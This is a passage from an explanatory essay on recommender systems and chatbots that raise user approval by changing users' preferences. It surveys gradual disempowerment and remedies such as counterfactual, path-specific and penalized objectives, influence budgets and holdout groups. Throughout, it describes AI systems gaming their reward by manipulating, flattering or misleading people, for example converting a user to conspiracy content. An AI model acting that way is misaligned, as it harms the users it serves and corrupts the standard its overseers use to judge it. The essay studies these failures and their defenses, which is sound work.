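The closer the two values are, the more patience the listener needs. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20 steps. Less patient listeners accept the tempting songs and keep getting them. The condition applies to listeners whose tastes are too rare to shape what the system offers by default. If enough people want calm music, the system will offer it even to impatient listeners.

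This is easier when the listener can object with little effort. Suppose the app adds a "not interested" button that takes 1 unit of effort to press, and the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm ones. The listener can then use the button to object while still accepting some of the singer's songs, and the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. If repeated plays raised the value of the singer's songs from 8 to 9.5, the required horizon would quadruple. If they raised it above 10, the listener would no longer have a reason to steer the system towards calm music. Planning ahead is therefore most useful before a system has had much influence. The system in the model can respond to a refusal only by recommending something else, but one that could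 change users' tastes might also be able to stop the refusals by doing so.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure of correction across a whole society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less need to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because competition already rewards companies and governments that replace people with cheaper or faster machines.

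Their account of culture is the most relevant to the problem of approval, since culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. They argue that in the past, the most harmful ideas tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without relying on people.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the connections through which one part of society could correct another can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI did most of the work and the state taxed it to give everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. It would also be hard to measure a decline in how well these systems serve people, because many of them have no external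 reference point.

Most of this argument holds even if no one's preferences change. People could know exactly what they had lost, object to it, and still be unable to do anything about it. With the reading app, by contrast, the operator would respond to objections, but the users no longer have any.

Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude. They consider the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* more permanent and pervasive than anything they measured, but they suggest an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort the values expressed in the teams' work, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people value.

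An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. Human owners of capital would receive the income from AI and could still shape culture as its main customers. People harmed by AI-made culture would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Truthful AI advisers could warn everyone, and a gradual process would leave time to respond.

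These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power, but two of them depend on people's standards staying sound. People can copy those who flourish only if they can still recognize flourishing. Poverty and illness would be easy to see, but a loss of curiosity might not be, especially if most people had lost it. Truthful advisers help only people who want to hear the truth, and the post itself describes a world in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger and these people treat warnings as attacks on their status.

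*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control over the things people care about without keeping control over AI systems. The distinction between these two kinds of control is useful for the economy and the state, but less so for culture, where AI may also be changing what people care about.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out people who interpret what is happening, organize against it and come into conflict over it, possibly before the technology arrives. History supports this objection, and such resistance makes a steady loss of human power less likely. But opponents can lose, and a movement against AI-made culture would have to recruit people while enough of them still disliked that culture.

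## Ways to keep the standard independent of the system

An operator can act before users or outsiders object. When deciding how to score a system, the operator can choose a standard the system hasn't changed, reduce what the system gains by changing people, or consult people the system hasn't reached.

### Eight choices of standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which standard they use to value each step. As before, R_θ is the value that a person with standard θ gives to a step, and the person's standard is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end.

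| Objective | What the system maximizes | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R_{θ_t} | The person living through a moment judges it | It pays to change people into someone who approves |
| Final reward | Sum of R_{θ_H} | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Sum of R_{θ₀} | A changed standard no longer supplies the score | The first standard gets locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
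| Natural-shift reward | Sum of R_θ, weighted by how probable each θ is at step t under inaction | It allows for growth that would have happened anyway | It gives up on improving people's standards beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R_{θ_t}, using only policies that keep the standard on its baseline path | It rules out influence altogether | Often little except inaction is left |
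| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t} for the current step only | Later gains from influence don't count | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R_{θ*} for one chosen standard θ* | It uses the right standard, if there is one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every standard rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one standard without costing another | No version of the person loses | Often only inaction qualifies |

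In the example of Bob and the conspiracy feed, real-time reward favors converting him over three or more steps. Final reward favors it even with one step, because the converted Bob values that exposure at 100, while an unconverted Bob would value being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, in which annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

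Privileged reward avoids this if the designer can find a trustworthy θ*. One candidate, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put a person in that state and record their ratings.

### Lock-in and the would-be poet

The simplest remedy seems to be initial reward, in which the operator records what people want on the first day and the system scores every later result against that record. Later changes in people's tastes then can't affect the scores.

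Judging the system by Bob's recorded preferences protects him if he still has his natural standard when the operator records them. But if he already believes in conspiracies by then, the best policy under those preferences is to expose him to conspiracy content at every step, and to convert him again if he comes to his senses by chance. Recording his preferences a second time wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system had kept him converted, he would ask for more of the same.

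Natural-shift reward handles this case better. Left alone, a converted Bob returns to his natural standard after one step, so this objective applies the converted standard only to the first step. The best policy exposes him once more and then stops.

Derek is a harder case for both. He wants to be a poet but would dislike the life, and if left alone, he does nothing about his ambition.

Under initial reward, the assistant scores highest by pushing Derek into poetry and keeping him there, because that is what he wanted on the first day. This changes his standard as a side effect, although the objective doesn't reward the change itself. Natural-shift reward has the same result. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the objective keeps using that ambition after he has lost it. By his current standard, he loses 10 at every step while the assistant keeps him in poetry.

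### Why ParetoUD often permits only inaction

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π has this property if

E_π [ sum of R_θ ] ≥ E_{π_noop} [ sum of R_θ ] for every standard θ the person could reach

The system picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats on one standard without doing worse on another. The comparison uses total scores, so a policy can score poorly on a standard at one step and make up for it later.

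Fixing a bug that made articles load slowly in the reading app would qualify, because both science fans and celebrity fans would be better off. For Bob, only leaving him alone qualifies. His natural standard gives 10 to every step of inaction and −100 to every exposure, so a single exposure puts the total below that of inaction. The same is true for Diana and her trainer, because their case has the same numbers.

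The condition covers every standard the system could produce, including those it never will. If an app could turn people against almost any article, it would have to satisfy those hypothetical readers too. A system with more power over people therefore tends to have fewer permitted actions. This caution is sensible, but it makes ParetoUD least useful for the most powerful systems, which are the ones that most need an objective.

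Carroll and colleagues reply that if only inaction meets the criterion, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think that this makes the criterion trivial in practice and that designers have to say which changes in people's preferences count as improvements.

The eight objectives also need different information. Real-time, final and myopic reward need only ratings collected at the right moment, which may be one reason existing systems resemble them. Natural-shift reward, the constrained version and ParetoUD depend on standards the person doesn't currently have. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these from other people, assuming that one person's present standard can show what another's might become. They tested the objectives only on small invented cases, so nobody knows how often ParetoUD would allow any useful action with real users.

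### The envelope that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any process of learning a reward function uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a message in an envelope. An agent could receive any of three instructions:

- Maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the one that will be in the envelope in an hour's time.
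- Maximize the one that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched you on.

A standard based on a message that already exists is safe from interference. If the message has yet to be written, the standard is highly riggable, since the agent can write the message itself. A third option is to use the message that would have been written without the agent. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the message would otherwise have been. Unlike an existing message, this option also lets people make up their minds after the agent starts, as long as they do so in a world without the agent.

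To turn this into a formula, the designer picks a default policy π. In each possible environment μ, the designer works out which histories h the default would have produced and what the original learning process would have concluded from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The right-hand side does not include the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent can gather evidence about which environment it is in but can't change the answer.

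The comparison agent in the researchers' grid world worked this way. Its default was to walk to the mother, and it asked her only when it couldn't predict her answer.

The operator might instruct the reading app to maximize the yes answers that users would have given tonight if the app had never launched. The operator would have to estimate those answers, and the estimate would get worse each year as fewer people resembled users who had never had the app. The operator would also have to define the default precisely. Even in the grid world, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a full definition has to specify what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A user who had learned to love astronomy through the app would keep getting articles that matched the preferences they would have had without it.

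The experiments involved no people. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process can be almost unriggable and still let people modify it as it runs.

### Cutting the path through people's tastes

Counterfactual reward holds the system's target fixed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats counterfactual reward as a special case of a more general method, which leaves some of a system's effects out of its score.

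They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the reading app, the day's selection can affect the yes answers by three routes:

- selection → articles read → yes answers
- selection → tastes → yes answers
- selection → articles read → tastes → yes answers

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, shows how to read incentives off such diagrams. A system can have an incentive to control something if and only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its score. Here two chains run through users' tastes, so the app can have an incentive to control those tastes.

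To remove it, the designer deletes the arrows that lead from the selection, and from the articles read, to tastes. Deleting only the first would leave the third route open. The arrows still exist in the world, and people's tastes go on changing. But training now scores each selection as if tastes had developed the way they would have under some default selection. If a is the selection, ā the default, and Z(ā) the tastes that would have followed from the default, the score is

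E [ total reward | the app chooses a, and tastes are Z(ā) ]

The app could show celebrity stories for 30 days at 0.50 yes answers per user per day, then get 0.65 a day because tastes had changed. Over a year, this gives 30 × 0.50 + 335 × 0.65 = 232.75 yes answers per user, compared with 365 × 0.62 = 226.3 for leaving tastes alone. With tastes held at their default, celebrity stories get 0.50 a day all year, for a total of 182.5, so the app no longer gains from the campaign.

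Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective on an agent whose task is to get an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. When the researchers made the second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route, because the path was now clear.

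This flexibility is a drawback when the reading app itself changes users' tastes. The app should adapt if an election changes those tastes, but it would adapt in the same way to changes it had caused by accident.

The method therefore protects people only from influence that training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if that part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions. But the articles that best fit someone's present views might also radicalize them, in which case an app trained only to please them would do harm even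 with no incentive to change their views.

Their second experiment shows the problem. They used the simulated news readers of Krueger and colleagues, whose interest in a topic grows whenever they see it. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as fair game, since it seems acceptable to win loyalty by good service. The designers need some way to estimate how interests would have developed by default, so the researchers tried three:

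- simulating a recommender that picks topics at random
- assuming that each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step
- keeping interests at their starting values

All three methods slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping slowed it at first but ended with more drift. None of these methods stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed readers' interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often.

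Outside a simulation, the default tastes are difficult to estimate. The operator would need to know how people would respond to a month of celebrity stories if their tastes stayed as they would have been without those stories, and no real user is in that position. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. They also did not test the method on real users. An app trained this way would also have no incentive to teach people to enjoy something new, even if they would be glad of it afterwards.

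### Penalizing shifts in simulated users

An operator could also let changes in taste count but penalize the system for them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before deployment. A model learns from records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. It infers each person's tastes and predicts how they would develop under a new recommender. The designers then list some "safe shifts" that they trust not to do much harm, and penalize the recommender for moving people away from these shifts.

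The researchers used two safe shifts. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur with a recommender that picks items at random, their stand-in for having no recommender. For each item a person chooses, let r(u) be its value to somebody with tastes u. The recommender maximizes the total over time of

r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(starting tastes) + ν₂ × r(tastes under random recommendations)

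where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe shifts count. With both at 1, suppose celebrity stories earn 0.65 from changed users of the reading app and 0.50 by either safe standard, while science earns 0.62 by all three. Celebrity stories then score 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.65 and science scores 1.86, so science wins. But if the changed users said yes more than 86% of the time, celebrity stories would win after all. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, which can't happen when the designer has cut the path altogether.

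Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. At each of ten steps, a user picked an item from a list and was more likely to pick one that matched their tastes. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so shifting users toward those tastes raised engagement. The researchers gave the three terms equal weight.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
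|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender pushed users' tastes into one small region. Users liked the items it then gave them, but the same items had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty kept changes in taste much closer to both safe shifts.

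Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that the paper describes as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. The higher sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalized recommenders to maximize that sum.

The researchers trained those recommenders directly on the simulated users. A real operator would have to train on the learned model instead, so they tried that too. The penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized recommender. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm, scoring the unpenalized one at 7.17, more than twice its true score.

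The method also relies on knowing how tastes lead to choices. An operator can compare predicted choices with real ones but can't check the inferred tastes directly. The list of safe shifts will always be incomplete, so the method penalizes some good changes along with bad ones. The researchers call the work a first step, and it has not yet been tested with real users.

### A budget for influence

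Kanwal and Tran set a hard limit instead of a price. Writing Δ(t) for the distance at step t between people's expected preferences and the baseline, they accept a policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Suppose the operator of the reading app measures the share of reading time users want to spend on celebrity stories, and sets the influence budget B at 60 percentage points over 30 days and the daily limit δ_max at 5 points. A shift of 2 points that lasts all 30 days uses the whole budget. A shift of 20 points that vanishes after a day uses a third of the budget but exceeds the daily limit.

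Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls the distance from the baseline. A jump of 5 points overnight would pass, while a much slower drift of a tenth of a point a day would fail after 50 days. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each day's distance with the previous day's.

A budget also leaves the incentive to change tastes in place. An app that gains approval by changing tastes will do best by using its budget on the changes that raise approval most, and any points it uses to teach somebody chemistry leave fewer for celebrities. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. One bars the system from increasing people's factual errors about matters that affect what they want, which would rule out the false "fact-checked" label. Another requires that people still endorse the whole course of events at the end. This limit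 has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have shaped the preferences of the people endorsing it.

They present this as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budget should be. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline can be wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need a large change.

### What people outside the experiment would say

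Each of these methods needs an estimate of what people would want without the system. The most direct way to get one is to keep some people away from it.

Suppose 60% of the reading app's 1,000 users approve of the current selection. The operator gives a new selection to 500 users chosen at random and holds out the other 500, who keep the old one. After three months, 80% of the exposed users approve of the new selection. The operator then shows it to the held-out users for one evening, and 45% approve. With groups this size, chance could account for about 6 points of the 35-point gap.

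Approval has risen by 20 points, from 60% to 80%, and the held-out group makes it possible to split that rise in two:

80 − 60 = (45 − 60) + (80 − 45) = −15 + 35

The new selection is 15 points worse than the old one by the standard users would have had without the system's influence. The change in their standard added 35 points. If 75% of the held-out users had approved instead, most of the rise would have come from better service, but the nightly answers would have looked the same.

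It is also worth showing the old selection to the exposed users. Suppose half of them approve:

| | Old selection | New selection |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out users | 60% | 45% |
| Exposed users | 50% | 80% |

Each group prefers what it has been getting. The operator now knows that exposure changed the standard, but the table doesn't show which group is right or how the app changed people's minds. The app may have taught them enough to enjoy articles they couldn't follow before, or it may have misled them or worn them down.

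Further tests can narrow this down. The operator could correct every false claim the app has made and ask the exposed users again. If their approval fell from 80% to 50%, falsehoods would explain most of the gap. The operator could also give the held-out users an honest introduction to the new subjects. If their approval rose from 45% to 75%, information would explain most of the gap. If neither test changed much, habit or repeated exposure would be the likelier explanation. Whether influencing users in that way amounts to manipulation is partly an ethical question.

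Several things can spoil the comparison:

- **Departures.** If 100 of the exposed users had left and 80% of the remaining 400 said yes, the true figure for all 500 could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on what the others would have said.
- **Contact.** Held-out users may have friends who talk about the new articles all day, which makes the gap look too small.
- **Novelty.** People may dislike a selection on the first evening only because it is unfamiliar.
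- **Fit.** If the app tailors articles to each user, the held-out users need equally well-tailored ones, or the gap will include how well the app knows people.
- **Repetition.** Each test exposes the held-out users a little more, so the operator eventually needs new ones.

The held-out group also can't reveal any influence from before the two groups separated.

The main drawback is that half the users go without the new selection for three months, though an operator with millions of users could withhold it from a far smaller share. The randomized experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared real users' political attitudes and behaviour, but not how those users judged the same selection.

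The held-out users' answers are safer as a check on the app than as training data. Training on them would be a practical version of Armstrong's third envelope, and it would remove the reward for changing the exposed users. But the held-out users see each selection only once, so the app would learn to choose items that make a good first impression, which clickbait does very well.

### Later judgements, outcomes and outside evaluators

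An operator that can't keep a holdout group can ask the same people again later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot companies should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals.

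One example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one occasion, but repeated for weeks, it may keep the user from facing the truth. Rating each reply separately would not reveal this. Asking the user again later might, if they now wish they had seen the truth sooner.

Delaying the evaluation helps most when the influence wears off before the follow-up. Someone persuaded by a chatbot's one-sided argument may return to their earlier view within a month. But if they use the chatbot every day, it has another month to influence them. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet, would report no regret after a year. Training on the follow-ups would make things worse, because it would reward the system for making people less inclined to regret anything as well as for giving better advice.

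Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, and that collecting them at scale could become surveillance. They respond that participation should be voluntary and the data minimal, and that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects people's lives without anybody checking how. Because follow-ups may be sparse, they suggest training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. That would give the developer far more data, but also add another proxy for the system to exploit. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test such a model.

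Outcomes other than opinions are harder to influence by changing what people want. An operator can check whether users of a chemistry tutor can balance an equation, or whether people who asked about money have less debt. Many other things affect debt, so the operator still needs a comparison group, and somebody has to decide which outcomes matter. Some measures of well-being are less independent because they rely on people's judgments of their own lives. Anderson and colleagues recommend established questionnaires of this kind, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Alice might well score higher on it than before even if a blood test showed that her health had got worse.

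Studies with real users have found differences between approval and outcomes. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve.

Outside evaluators can judge things that questionnaires don't cover. A panel of people who don't use the reading app could compare a month of its selections with a month from last year, without knowing which is which. This assumes that the panel's standard is sound and relevant. Members may use a rival app that has changed them in similar ways, or may want to please the operator who pays them. They also become less independent as they read more of the app's articles, so the operator has to keep replacing them. And they may disagree with users for reasons unrelated to influence, as Meta's researchers feared when they switched from annotators' ratings to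 users' heart reactions.

Companies use outside judgement on real products, but it helps only if it can overrule user approval. OpenAI's expert testers did not have that power before the GPT-4o update.
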